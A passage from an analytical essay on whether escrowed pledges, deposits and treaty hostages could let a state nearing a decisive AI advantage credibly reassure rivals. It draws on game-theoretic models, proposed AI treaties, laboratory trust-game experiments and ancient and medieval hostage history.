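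- A *reducible cost* is one that the state pays now and can recover later, depending on how it behaves. Quek's example is a country that builds bomb shelters and gets some of the benefit back if there is a war. Escrow belongs here too, except that the giver recovers its deposit by keeping the peace.

Patell and Guest doubt that tying hands would be enough by itself. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited. Other countries normally punish a cheat in their later dealings with it, but a dominant state might no longer need to deal with them. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over first strikes, which would make breaking the promise more politically damaging, though probably not damaging enough. Escrow is attractive mainly because it doesn't depend on anyone being angry about a broken promise.

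### The game

In their appendices, Patell and Guest compare the four signals in one simple game between a leader that is about to gain a decisive advantage and a rival that fears it. Chance first determines whether the leader is restrained or aggressive, and only the leader learns which. The leader then chooses the size of its signal, $m$. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. A war reduces each side's payoff by $c$ and ends the game. If there is no war, the leader gains its advantage and either exploits it or holds back.

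Exploiting the advantage is worth $V_D$ to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. It costs the rival $V_B$, which is more than $c$, so a rival that was certain of being trampled would rather fight. An aggressive leader's payoffs are:

| Signal | The rival attacks | The leader exploits its advantage | The leader holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | $-c$ | $V_D - m$ | $0$ |
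| Sunk cost | $-c - m$ | $V_D - m$ | $-m$ |
| Instalment cost | $-c$ | $V_D - m$ | $-m$ |
| Reducible cost | $-c - m$ | $V_D - m$ | $0$ |

A restrained leader has the same payoffs with $V_D$ set to zero.

Once the leader has its advantage, only the last two columns matter. With a sunk or instalment cost, $m$ appears in both and cancels out, so an aggressive leader will exploit its advantage however much it has paid. If it has tied its hands, it pays $m$ only for breaking its promise. It therefore holds back if

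$$m \geq V_D.$$

This is the size condition from the economic theory of pledges, with certain forfeiture and with dominance as the gain from breach.

When the penalty is this large, both kinds of leader accept it. Their acceptance doesn't show the rival which kind it faces, but it doesn't need to know, because neither kind will trample the rival. In this equilibrium, the rival would attack a leader that accepted a smaller penalty, because it would take that as a sign of aggression.

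A sunk cost can't show a rival whether it faces a restrained or an aggressive leader. Suppose war would mean a loss of 20 for each side, and dominance is worth 50 to an aggressive leader. A restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would accept up to 70, because they would avoid the loss of 20 and later gain 50. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore also deter the restrained one.

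A refundable deposit usually doesn't reveal whether a leader is restrained or aggressive either. If only restrained leaders posted it, an aggressive leader that refused would face a war and lose 20. By posting the deposit and then holding back, it could avoid the war and get 0, so it would post the deposit too.

Patell and Guest find one exception. An aggressive leader may worry that if it leaves its advantage unused, its rival will develop powerful AI of its own. Let $r$ be the leader's loss from this risk. If $r$ is at least $c$ and the deposit is at least $V_D + c$, an aggressive leader would rather fight now than post the deposit. The deposit then separates the two kinds of leader, but an aggressive leader goes to war.

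Appendix E repeats the analysis for reducible costs, with the same resulting threshold, $m \geq V_D$. The payoffs differ only in that the leader also loses its deposit if the rival attacks. That would be a strange rule for a real escrow agreement, because a giver would want its deposit back after an unprovoked attack, and a custodian that kept it would be punishing the victim.

### When a pledge of 10 stops working

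Suppose the leader has deposited 10, and an aggressive leader would gain 5 by trampling its rival. Breaking the promise would leave it with 5 − 10 = −5, compared with 0 for keeping it, so it keeps the promise. Now suppose that progress in AI raises the gain to 50 while the deposit stays the same. Breaking the promise is now worth 50 − 10 = 40, so an aggressive leader will break it.

The rival may attack before this happens. Suppose it would lose 20 by going to war and 100 by being trampled. If it foresees that the gain from cheating will reach 50, and thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the leader is aggressive, it does better to attack today, even though the deposit is now twice the gain. This is Powell's result with a pledge added. The pledge has to outweigh the largest gain that the giver will face while the promise lasts. If only 60% of breaches lead to forfeiture, as in the earlier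 example of the border province, a gain of 50 requires a pledge of about 83.

Patell and Guest list the size of the deposit as one of three difficulties with escrow. A deposit that is too large is politically impossible, and one that is too small will not stop an aggressive leader. A sum that seems enormous now might also become trivial to a country that powerful AI had made many times richer. If a deposit of 10 came to feel like 2, for example, it would no longer deter the country from gaining 5 by breaking its promise.

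One remedy they suggest is to place in escrow something that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. The United States might deposit the original Declaration of Independence. Economic growth could not produce another, so the pledge would still be worth 10 when money was worth 2. But it would have to be worth 50, and a government willing to destroy a rival state seems unlikely to give up the plan for the sake of a document. An asset whose value rose with the power of AI, as that of advanced chips might, would work better.

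They also suggest that the deposit could grow with the American economy. This would let a country start with a sum it can afford, but a rising state may break its promise to add to the deposit later. Suppose the leader has deposited 10 and is due to raise this to 50 before its gain reaches 50. It can refuse, forfeit the 10, wait for its advantage and then take the 50. It ends up with 40, the same as if no increase had been planned.

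A missed payment at least warns the rival while it can still respond. If the rival would then attack or resume its own AI programme, the leader has a reason to keep paying. A growing pledge therefore works only if it is backed by another threat, often of force. Power must also shift gradually, because if the leader's gain jumped from 5 to 50 between two payments, the rival would get no useful warning.

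Choosing the rate of growth is also hard, because a state may become more able to cheat without appearing any stronger. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. At the start of the pause, a follower that secretly resumed development would need 12 months to catch up. After two years it would need only 5.7 months, because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, even though the gap between their AI systems has not changed. Gan distinguishes this from the shifts in Powell's work because the visible balance stays the same.

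Gan's countries rely on inspections and the threat to resume development rather than on pledges. On Gan's illustrative numbers, the inspections needed to deter cheating become too expensive after about 19 months. On the same numbers, a pledge could also weaken over time. An inspection rate just high enough to deter cheating at the start would catch a secret programme in time in about 32% of cases then, but in only about 17% after two years. If a country that has cheated and already pulled ahead can ignore the custodian, the pledge must nearly double over those two years to keep the same deterrent effect. A schedule of payments should therefore follow the number of chips a country has, as well as what its AI systems can visibly do.

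Patell and Guest also discuss a way to remove the gain from breach, which they call a *foreclosure guarantee*. A state acts now to make trampling very difficult or impossible later, for instance by building only AI systems that lack the necessary abilities or refuse to help. If this worked, no pledge would be needed. But developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and a rival would have to be sure that no secret systems existed. The leader might also use AI for ordinary research and turn the resulting inventions into weapons that did not depend on AI.

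### When the giver gets its pledge back

A giver will want to know when it will get its property back, which is another difficulty Patell and Guest raise. If the custodian returns the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive leader can wait for that date and attack the next day. It can do the same if the custodian returns the deposit as soon as AI reaches an agreed level.

Returning the deposit in stages makes the loss of protection less abrupt, but can also make it happen sooner. Suppose the custodian returns a deposit of 10 in five yearly payments of 2, while the gain from breach stays at 5. After the third payment only 4 is left, so an aggressive leader can gain by breaking its promise. Staged return is safe only if the gain from breach falls at least as fast as the deposit. That might happen if the rival were catching up, but a leader approaching a decisive advantage would get its deposit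 back just as the danger increased.

Patell and Guest see two ways around this. The giver could indefinitely leave in escrow something it can still use, such as chips it operates remotely. Or the custodian could keep the deposit for a long time after AI reaches the agreed level. The second arrangement protects the rival only for a limited period, but in that time the two sides could negotiate a more lasting settlement, or the rival could partly catch up.

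Existing treaties offer little guidance on when a promise has served its purpose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. They deal mainly with how a single state may leave. For example, the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union let either side withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had a similar clause, and the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

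Finke proposes a five-year treaty that would cap the computing power used to train an AI system. During those five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, which would have to cover the dangers of AI systems escaping control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on these conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A member could also leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because that is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to react if an outsider began to catch up.

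Finke's treaty has no pledges, and reputation is the main reason to comply with it. Adding a pledge would make the exit clause much more important. If a state could leave on four months' notice and get its deposit back, an aggressive leader would give notice shortly before it was ready to attack, and would forfeit nothing because it had not broken the treaty. But if withdrawal always meant forfeiture, states might refuse to join, because they could lose their deposit if they withdrew to respond to a threat from an outsider.

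A compromise would let a state leave the cap on four months' notice while its deposit stays in escrow for some years as security for a separate promise not to attack. The deposit would have to stay there for at least as long as the state could exploit any lead it gained by leaving.

The five-year deadline creates a similar temptation. If the deposits were returned whenever the members failed to agree on new conditions, a state that wanted its deposit back could block an agreement. Extending the escrow automatically after a failed negotiation would be safer. Finke's comparison of possible conditions also suggests a trade-off in deciding when to return the deposits. Everyone can tell when a date has passed, but that is little evidence that the danger has passed too. Progress in safety is a better measure of the danger, but states are more likely to disagree about whether it has happened.

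### A giver that can take its pledge back

Patell and Guest's remaining difficulty is that a leader strong enough to overpower its rival might also take its deposit back before the custodian could destroy it. They also consider assets that would disable themselves automatically. The stronger a state is, the less likely it is to lose its deposit after a breach, so the deposit has to be larger. If the state would gain 50 from a breach and has a one-in-four chance of losing the deposit, the deposit has to be at least 200. If the leader is certain to recover it, no deposit is large enough.

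As a state that has given a pledge becomes more powerful, it gains more by cheating, cares less about a fixed sum of money, and has a better chance of getting that money back. A custodian that could resist the United States today might be unable to resist it once it has a decisive advantage.

Type shift, in which a restrained leader turns aggressive, is a smaller problem for a pledge than Patell and Guest's appendix suggests. They calculate that if the chance of this is $p$, the rival will refrain from attacking only if $p \leq c/V_B$, which is 20% in the example. But by their payoffs, a penalty of at least $V_D$ stops an aggressive leader too, so the shift should not matter. The limit applies when the pledge is too small to hold an aggressive leader, or when a later leader might value dominance more than the agreement allowed for. A large enough pledge would also bind a government's successors,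 which is an advantage over assurances about that government's character.

### How much reassurance a rival needs

Patell and Guest concede that their measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was convinced both that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use it. But they think real rivals are likely to be much less certain. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, or that it would use the advantage against anyone. The rival may also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case the reassurance only has to last until the rival catches up.

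In the game, the rival loses 20 from a war and 100 from being trampled, so it attacks only if it puts the chance of being trampled above 20%. If it thinks each of the three steps is 70% likely, given the ones before it, the overall chance is about 34% and it attacks. A pledge that stopped half of the leaders who would otherwise trample the rival would cut the chance to about 17%, and the rival would wait.

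In the game, all aggressive leaders value dominance equally, so a pledge stops either all of them or none. Real leaders presumably differ, so a pledge of 10 might prevent a war by deterring a mildly tempted government, even if it were far too small to stop the most ambitious one.

The strength of this argument depends on how much worse the rival thinks being trampled would be than war. If it would lose 1,000 from being trampled and only 20 from war, it would attack at any risk of being trampled above 2%, and the pledge would have to stop nearly everyone from trampling it. If a preventive war could turn nuclear and the rival would lose 80 from it, compared with 100 from being trampled, it would tolerate a risk of up to 80%. A modest pledge is therefore most likely to be enough between states that have strong reasons to avoid war.

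## What laboratory experiments with posted pledges found

The theory of pledges assumes that people work out how a pledge changes everyone's incentives and act accordingly. Researchers have tested this by paying volunteers, mostly students, to play simple games in which a player can first post a pledge. Some used the trust game, and others used the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players simultaneously decide whether to cooperate. Each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat.

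*Hostages as a commitment device* (Raub and Keren, 1993) tested a mathematical model of pledges on several scenarios, and *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting* (Keren and Raub, 1993) described several prisoner's dilemma experiments. Looking back on the first paper and on later trust-game experiments, Raub concluded that trust and cooperation depend strongly on whether the victim of a breach receives the forfeited pledge.

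The simplest theory does not predict this result, since a large enough pledge should prevent any breach. The players were evidently less sure that their partners would keep their promises. The result gives states a reason to prefer deposits that a custodian would pay to the injured party over deposits that the custodian would destroy, although the party that stands to be paid then has a reason to make false accusations.

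### When a player could have posted a pledge and did not

Chris Snijders had 208 students in Groningen and Amsterdam play trust games with various payoffs. He promised each student at least 10 guilders, then about $6, and about 15% could earn up to 120 guilders. In five games, a student decided whether to let a partner divide a sum of money, at the risk that the partner would take most of it. In five later games, the partner could first post a pledge, and the students said what they would do if the partner did not.

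When the partner posted no pledge, the payoffs were the same as in the first five games, which did not involve pledges, so a player who cared only about money should have made the same choice in both. In Snijders's own analysis, which Gautschi (2002) reports in *Trust and Exchange*, the estimated chance that a student would trust the partner fell from 13% in the first five games to 3% when the pledge was missing. Gautschi thinks students took the missing pledge as a sign that the partner was untrustworthy, but since everybody played the games without pledges first, some may have become warier as they went on.

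If he is right, proposing pledges in a negotiation can be risky. A government may refuse to post one because it cannot afford to or fears that the holder will never return it. Its rival may still take the refusal as evidence of bad intentions and trust it less than if nobody had raised the idea.

In Snijders's data, students were much less trusting when they had more to lose themselves, but the partner's possible gain from cheating, which the theory emphasises, had no measurable effect on trust. This fits with the importance of compensation, which reduces the truster's loss.

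### Deposits above and below the gain from cheating

*Efficiency in the trust game* (Bracht and Feltovich, 2007) reports an experiment that tested whether the size of a pledge matters as the theory says. It involved 288 people, mostly undergraduates in London and Exeter. An investor has £2, which she can keep or hand over. If she hands it over, it grows to £8, and the recipient either shares this equally or keeps it all. In some versions he first puts a deposit in escrow, which he loses only if he keeps the £8. A forfeited deposit goes to no one. Keeping the £8 gains him £4 more than sharing it, so a £3 deposit is too small to deter a recipient who cares only about money, while a £6 deposit is large enough.

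All players first played five rounds without deposits, in which investors handed over their money 54% of the time and recipients shared 36% of the time. They then played ten more rounds, each with a different partner, under one of five sets of rules. In two of these sets the recipient chose the deposit, and in two others a computer imposed it. Players were paid their earnings from two randomly drawn rounds and took home about £10 on average.

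| Deposits available | Deposit made | Investors who trusted (recipient chose deposit) | Recipients who then shared | Investors who trusted (computer chose deposit) | Recipients who then shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40% | 41% | – | – |
| £0 or £3 | £0 | 14% | 0 of 9 | 21% | 16% |
| £0 or £3 | £3 | 59% | 39% | 59% | 43% |
| £0, £3 or £6 | £0 | 12% | 1 of 3 | 8% | 2 of 8 |
| £0, £3 or £6 | £3 | 23% | 3 of 8 | 32% | 35% |
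| £0, £3 or £6 | £6 | 92% | 97% | 100% | 95% |

*The first row has no deposit, so nobody chose one.*

When recipients could make the £6 deposit, they did so 76% of the time. Investors then nearly always trusted them, and only 3% of those trusted kept the money. Across all rounds under these rules, including those with smaller deposits, investors handed over their money 74% of the time, compared with 40% when there were no deposits.

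The £6 deposit worked just as well when the computer imposed it. This suggests that it worked mainly through deterrence, because if its main effect had been to reveal which recipients were honest, a deposit they had not chosen should have been less reassuring. That result is encouraging for treaties that would require the same deposit of every member.

A binding deposit also did better than a scheme that Bracht and Feltovich describe, in which James Andreoni and Hal Varian let each player offer to pay the other for cooperating. Players in that scheme cooperated only about 70% of the time, even when the offers were large enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

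The £3 deposit was more troublesome because many investors trusted it even though too few recipients shared to justify that trust. When it was the largest available, recipients made it 77% of the time and 59% of investors trusted them, but only 39% of the trusted recipients shared. An investor who hands over £2 gets £4 back if the recipient shares, so she needs him to share at least half the time to break even. At 39%, she gets back about £1.60 on average. Sharing fell from about 50% to zero over the ten rounds, and investors became more cautious.

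Together, these players also achieved less of the possible gains from trade than players without deposits (35% compared with 40%), even though they invested more often. The difference came from the £3 that disappeared each time a recipient cheated. A deposit that passed to the investor would have avoided this waste.

A small penalty might also do harm by making people feel they have paid for the right to cheat. Bracht and Feltovich discuss another experiment in which players who threatened a partner with a weak punishment often got nothing back. They found only limited signs of such an effect in their own experiment, where recipients with £3 at stake shared about as often as those in games without deposits.

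Investors seem to have judged a deposit partly by comparing it with the largest one available. When £6 was available, only 23% trusted a recipient who had chosen £3. Trust in a £3 deposit also fell, from 59% to 32%, when the computer had chosen it, even though the recipient had then revealed nothing about his intentions. Investors also rarely trusted a recipient to whom the computer had assigned no deposit. The partner's refusal may therefore explain less of the loss of trust in Snijders's experiment than Gautschi supposes. People may be less willing to take a risk when they can see that a safer arrangement was possible.

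In a negotiation, this could lead states to accept an inadequate pledge because nobody has offered a larger one, or to reject an adequate pledge because a larger one has been proposed.

### When both sides have to pledge

Only one player can cheat in the trust game. Rival states usually fear each other, so the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players can cheat, is a closer match. In an experiment with 216 students, Mlicki and two colleagues at Utrecht University let both players post pledges at the same time. In the version that Gautschi analyses, players get 8 guilders each if both cooperate and 4 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, that player gets 10 and the other gets 2. A pledge is worth 4 guilders, and a player who posts one and then cheats loses it.

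Cheating pays 2 guilders more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so a pledge of 4 is easily large enough to deter it. If both players post one, both will cooperate and get 8. The theory nevertheless predicts that neither will post, because the decision to post a pledge is itself a prisoner's dilemma. If a player's partner has posted a pledge, the player knows that the partner will cooperate, so he can get 8 by posting one too or 10 by posting nothing and cheating. If the partner posts nothing, the partner will cheat, and the player gets 4 if he also posts nothing and cheats, but only 2 if he posts a pledge and cooperates.

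Gautschi looked at 23 students who played this version and posted nothing. Six of them had cooperated in an earlier game without pledges, but only two cooperated now. The students thought they were playing against another student, but their opponent was a computer program that had cheated in the earlier game and never posted a pledge. The drop in cooperation fits other evidence that a missing pledge reduces trust, but the experiment cannot rule out that the students had simply learned from the earlier game.

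In other versions of the game, it made sense for each player to post a pledge if the other did, but that alone did not persuade the students. They posted pledges and cooperated when posting also gave them the highest guaranteed minimum payoff. Having to pay to post a pledge discouraged them, while a bonus for posting made no difference. Governments that plan for the worst case may behave similarly, so a mutual pledge should protect whoever commits first.

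Gerber and Wichardt (2009), in *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, designed a deposit scheme with this protection. A public good, such as a stable climate, benefits everybody, including those who do not pay for it. Each party first decides whether to pay a deposit. If even one refuses, the others get their deposits back and nobody is bound. If everybody pays, each party gets its deposit back as soon as it contributes its share to the public good. A party that does not contribute loses its deposit.

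Suppose four countries could each spend 10 on cutting pollution, and each country's cuts are worth 5 to each of the four. If all four make cuts, each gets benefits of 20 for a cost of 10 and is 10 better off. But a country that makes cuts gets back only 5 of the 10 it spends. If the other three make cuts, it can save its money and be 15 better off instead of 10. All four can see this, so without an agreement none makes cuts and none gains anything.

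If all four countries deposit 6 each, a country that makes no cuts still saves a net 5 but loses its deposit. When the other three make cuts, it ends up 9 better off if it makes none and 10 better off if it makes its own. The saving and the penalty are the same whatever the others do, so a country does better to make its cuts even if it expects the others to cheat.

The remaining question is whether each country will pay the deposit. A country that refuses releases the others too, so it cannot enjoy their cuts for free and has to choose between 10 and nothing. Gerber and Wichardt show more generally that, with suitable deposits, it is an equilibrium for everybody to commit and then contribute in full. The same rule would solve the problem in the Utrecht game. A player who posted nothing could no longer get 10 from a partner who had posted a pledge, because the partner would get the pledge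 back and both would end up with 4.

The scheme's weakness is that any one country can block it. Suppose a fourth country values each set of cuts at 2. Joining would cost it 10 and bring it 8, so it refuses, and the other three each lose a gain of 10. They could sign a treaty without it and each still gain 5. But if they are known to be willing to do that, each country would like to be the one left out, which gets 15 without spending anything. The threat to abandon the whole agreement keeps every country in only if the others would carry it out.

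The prompt refund makes the scheme safer for the giver, because the custodian holds the money only until the giver has done its part. The scheme suits promises to pay for or dismantle something, but not a promise never to attack, which has no point of completion.

With threats such as climate change and pandemics in mind, economists have tested a laboratory agreement that required members to pay a refundable deposit when they ratified it. They found that such an agreement can increase contributions to a public good.

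### How far the results carry over to states

Students playing for £10 have little at stake, but this may affect the results less than one would expect. Bracht and Feltovich note that trust games without pledges have produced broadly similar results in many countries and at very different stakes, including sums as large as two weeks' income. This is some evidence that individuals would behave similarly with more at stake, but much weaker evidence about a government that thinks its survival is at risk.

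Laboratory players may also cooperate because they feel personally obliged to repay trust. In an experiment by Snijders and Gideon Keren with 172 students, a player could split a sum equally, leaving 60 for each, or take 100 and leave the other 20. The share who said they would split it equally was 35% if the other player had had no say, and 74% if the other player had given up a safe 40 to let them decide. A cabinet may feel less obliged to repay a rival's trust, so experiments could overstate how often states would keep a promise when the pledge is too small to deter them from breaking it.

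A larger problem is that the experimenter is a perfect holder of deposits. In Bracht and Feltovich's experiment, the software detected every breach, always took the deposit when one occurred, and never took it from an honest player. The experimenter also had no use for the money. The £6 deposit worked under these conditions, but it would have been too small if forfeiture had followed only 60% of breaches, because a recipient who kept the £8 would then have expected to lose £3.60 and gain £4.

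The gain from cheating was also fixed, so none of these experiments tested what happens to a deposit when a power shift raises that gain.

No player in these experiments could take back a forfeited deposit. The closest evidence on what happens when a player can go back on a pledge comes from an experiment by Andreoni, which Bracht and Feltovich describe. A seller could guarantee that a dissatisfied buyer could cancel the deal, but could sometimes refuse to honour the guarantee. Trust and fair dealing were highest when the guarantee was binding. Buyers were right to trust a non-binding guarantee less, since only 17% of sellers chose to honour it.

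## What happened to human hostages given under treaties

Ancient and medieval rulers gave their own children as hostages, and historians have traced what became of many of them. In *Hostages in the Middle Ages*, Kosto concludes that givers often broke agreements secured by hostages, but that holders seldom killed the hostages in response. This is puzzling because, in theory, a pledge deters cheating only if the giver expects to lose it after a breach, yet rulers went on demanding hostages for more than two thousand years.

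### How often the agreements failed

*Hostages in Republican Rome* (Walker, 2005) examines Roman practice alongside that of the Greeks, Carthaginians and Gauls. Walker found that revolts followed 35 (16.1%) of the 218 occasions when one side obtained hostages from another. For Caesar's campaigns in Gaul, where the sources are more detailed, the figure is 27.1%. Walker considers even the higher rate a success, because more than 70% of those who gave hostages did not revolt. Walker also argues that the custom could hardly have lasted so long among such different peoples unless it worked.

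Nobody knows how many of the 218 would have revolted without hostages, which weakens this argument. Thijs (2016) points out in *Hostages of Rome* that most of Rome's hostages came from communities that had formally surrendered. These communities usually also had to give up their weapons and accept a Roman garrison. Rome could make similar demands of a friendly city that had not surrendered. In 208 BC it suspected the Etruscan city of Arretium of planning to defect, and a Roman commander marched a legion into the city and demanded hostages. When the city's senators asked for two days to decide, he threatened to take all their children the next day if they delayed. The Romans took 120 children and installed a garrison. Any loyalty Arretium showed afterwards could have been due to the soldiers rather than the hostages.

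The count could also make hostages look less effective than they were. Holders presumably demanded them most often from the people they trusted least, who were the most likely to revolt in any case. Ancient authors had little reason to mention agreements that ended quietly. Walker found no explicit account of hostages going home on schedule under the terms of a treaty, although this must have happened often. Nearly all the returns that ancient authors did describe were favours, which the holder granted in the hope of getting something in exchange.

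Medieval records are no better. In *The State of Play*, the opening chapter of a volume of case studies, Bennett and Weikert (2016) note that surviving records often mention a hostage only once, and that those historians can trace are mostly famous men of high rank. The volume does not attempt a count. One of its contributors, Gwen Seabourne, disputes Kosto's description of hostages as given rather than taken. According to Bachrach's (2017) review of the volume, she argues that captors were far more likely to seize women than men to control their relatives' behaviour, often without the family's agreement.

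Better evidence comes from cases in which givers changed their behaviour after getting their hostages back. In about 440 BC the people of Samos wanted to break with Athens, which was keeping Samian hostages on the island of Lemnos. The Samians stole the hostages back before open war began. In 313 BC Asander, the ruler of Caria in what is now Turkey, got his brother out of the custody of Antigonus, one of Alexander the Great's former generals, before turning against Antigonus. The givers would have had little reason to take such risks if the hostages' safety had not mattered to them.

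Walker also lists seven cases in which ancient authors expressly say that fear for hostages kept the side that gave them obedient. Two involve hostages who passed from one holder to another. In Spain, many tribes stayed on Carthage's side until 209 BC, when the Roman general Scipio captured the city where the Carthaginians kept their hostages. He then released the hostages of tribes that came over to Rome. In 52 BC the Aedui, who had been Caesar's allies, seized the town where he kept his Gallic hostages and threatened to harm those of any tribe that hesitated to join the revolt against him.

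Neither case is conclusive. Scipio's victory also changed the balance of power in Spain, which gave the tribes another reason to switch sides, and Caesar, our source for the Aeduan threats, wanted his enemies to look brutal. Even so, the timing is more persuasive than the overall count. Both cases also show that hostages can be used against their original holder if someone else takes them by force.

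Carthage gave Rome hostages after losing a war in 201 BC, and for about fifty years it put up with repeated attacks from its neighbour Numidia. It began to resist in about 152 BC, which Walker thinks is when the last hostages went home. But no source gives the date of their return, and Walker infers it partly from the change in Carthage's behaviour, so it would be circular to cite the timing as evidence that the hostages had restrained Carthage.

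### How likely execution was

A history blogger, Beach Combing (2012), reports in *Hostage Taking in Ancient and Medieval Times* that Kosto found only about 30 cases, out of 1,500 medieval ones, in which holders killed hostages. That is 2%, but many of the 1,500 agreements must have ended without a breach, so the risk after a breach was higher. If medieval givers had broken their promises as rarely as Walker's ancient givers, there would have been about 240 breaches, and holders would have killed hostages after one in eight. If medieval givers had broken half of their promises, the figure would be one in 25.

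Suppose a father is certain the holder will notice a breach, and thinks there is a one-in-eight chance that the holder will then kill his son. By the size condition, he should keep his promise if he values his son's life at more than eight times what he would gain by cheating. If the chance is one in 25, the threshold is 25 times the gain. Many fathers would value a son's life that highly if cheating would gain them a castle, though perhaps not if it would gain them a kingdom. So the threat could have worked even though executions were rare, especially since a father also had to consider that his son might spend years in prison.

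### Two fathers who broke their promises

The English baron in Friedman's story was John Marshal. In 1152 King Stephen besieged his castle at Newbury, and John gave his young son William as a hostage during a truce to arrange the castle's surrender. John used the time to strengthen the castle instead. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied, in Beach Combing's version, that he still had "the hammers and anvils with which to forge better sons". Stephen spared William, who became one of the most celebrated knights in Europe and later governed England as regent for the child king Henry III.

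John may have been bluffing. If Stephen believed that John did not care about his son, killing the boy would achieve nothing, so John had reason to seem indifferent whatever he felt. The story comes from a verse biography that William's family commissioned after his death, and the poet may have embellished the dialogue. But holders did worry about being given hostages whom the givers did not much value. Bennett and Weikert note that King John, who later demanded hostages from his own barons on a large scale, had this concern.

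Francis I of France gave two of his sons as hostages to the emperor Charles V, whose army had captured Francis in battle in 1525. To get out of prison, Francis signed the Treaty of Madrid in January 1526, promising to hand over Burgundy and give up his claims in Italy. As security, France had to send his eldest son and either his second son or twelve leading nobles and commanders. Francis's mother, who was governing France in his absence, sent the two boys, aged eight and six, because the kingdom could not spare its generals. The exchange took place in March on the river between France and Spain.

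Francis had secretly declared before signing that he would not consider himself bound. Once he was free, he refused to give up Burgundy, offered money instead and joined an alliance against Charles. Charles kept the boys alive but sent away their French attendants and moved them to harsher quarters. When a French official saw them in 1529, the elder had forgotten how to speak French. In a new treaty that August, Charles stopped insisting on Burgundy and Francis promised a ransom of two million gold crowns. The boys came home in July 1530, after more than four years.

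The pledge did not deter Francis, who evidently thought Burgundy was worth the risk. He could reasonably guess that a Christian emperor would not murder two royal children. But Charles could still demand money for their return, and he got a great deal of it. This is close to the ransom problem in the theory. The breach was expensive for Francis, but he kept the province he had promised to give up.

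His promise was also unusually hard to secure with a pledge, because he made it in prison and keeping it would have meant giving up part of his kingdom. Those who give pledges seem more likely to keep promises that they would have wanted to make anyway, provided that the other side kept its own.

### Why holders spared hostages

A holder that kills its hostages loses its leverage, while one that imprisons them after a breach can still bargain with them. In 212 BC Rome was holding hostages from Tarentum and Thurii, two Greek cities in southern Italy, while Hannibal's army was nearby. The hostages tried to escape, and the Romans caught them, flogged them and threw them off a cliff. Their friends and relatives were so angry that both cities went over to Hannibal. Walker calls the executions legal but counterproductive, since the cities no longer had hostages in Rome to worry about.

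Living hostages could also be worth money. The blog post *War In History Volume 20, Number 3 presents a review of Hostages* (2014) summarises one reviewer's suggestion that holders spared hostages because killing them would have destroyed their value. When Rouen surrendered in 1449, for example, the English commander, the Duke of Somerset, promised the French king several other fortresses and a large payment, and gave eight hostages. Bachrach relates that when Somerset failed to carry out the agreement, the French reclassified the eight as prisoners of war, which protected their lives but left each of them to arrange his own release. Speculators bought some of the men in the hope of profiting from their ransoms, though not all of the speculators did.

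The English crown took no responsibility for freeing the eight hostages, who had to rely on their families and friends. A pledge deters a breach only if the loss falls on whoever decides whether to keep the promise, and here most of it fell on other people. A modern government that pledged its citizens' property might be just as careless with it.

Holders also disliked punishing people who had done nothing wrong. The historian Livy, writing under the emperor Augustus, has Scipio say that he would take revenge on rebels and not on their innocent hostages. This fits the little that is known about Roman practice. Walker could establish the hostages' fate for only three revolts against Roman commanders. In the first, the commander imprisoned them; in the second, Rome kept them in honourable custody for life; and in the third, the renegade general Sertorius killed some boys and sold others into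 slavery. Even these cases are a doubtful guide, because Thijs argues that the hostages in the first were not formal hostages and that Sertorius's conduct was hardly typical of Rome.

Stephen might have done better with a reputation for carrying out his threats, and some hostage holders seem to have wanted that reputation. When Diarmait of Leinster first rebelled against Ruadri of Connacht, who was holding his son, Ruadri warned him that he was risking the boy's head. Diarmait evidently did not believe the warning, or did not care enough to heed it. Beach Combing relates that he rebelled again and Ruadri sent him the head.

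In 1014 Cnut, later king of England, inherited hostages whom the English had given to his father. When the English took back their former king, Cnut had the hostages' hands, ears and noses cut off. Alice Hicklin, a contributor to Bennett and Weikert's volume, thinks he expected them to survive as visible reminders of English disloyalty.

Hostages were not necessarily treated more cruelly when their holders had a different religion. Bennett, in his chapter on the twelfth century, found that killings were fairly rare even between Christians and Muslims. Beach Combing, however, says that hostage-taking between religions often ended badly, and the best-known massacre is of this kind. In 1191 Richard I of England had about 2,700 Muslims beheaded outside Acre when Saladin did not meet the terms of the city's surrender on time.

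### A hostage who left and a king who came back

England captured King John II of France in battle in 1356. Under a treaty of 1360, France promised a ransom of three million gold crowns. John went home after a first payment of 400,000, and dozens of hostages took his place, including two of his sons, his brother and citizens of the main French towns. The rest was due in annual instalments, and Edward III of England would hold hostages until the last payment.

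The ransom payments soon fell behind. Edward moved the royal hostages to Calais, where he allowed them short absences on their word of honour. In 1363 John's son Louis, Duke of Anjou, left to see his wife and refused to return. John went back to England in January 1364. Chroniclers have often attributed his return to honour, but he also wanted to renegotiate the overdue ransom in London. Some people at the time suspected that he was going to enjoy himself. He died in England that April.

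Edward relied on Louis's word even though he was holding him because he did not fully trust Louis's father, John. The arrangement failed with Louis but in a sense worked with John, who, whatever his motives, returned to Edward's custody when nobody could have forced him to. Honour therefore secured John's return when custody could not, although Louis's example suggests that a hostage-holder should not count on it.

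France never paid the full ransom, and war resumed in 1369. Edward did not execute the remaining hostages. Some bought their freedom, some went home on leave and stayed there, and others died in England. One hostage, Enguerrand de Coucy, married Edward's daughter in 1365, and Edward released him without a ransom. When the war began again, Coucy would not fight for either side, so France lost a good soldier for several years.

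### A hostage who stopped being a pledge

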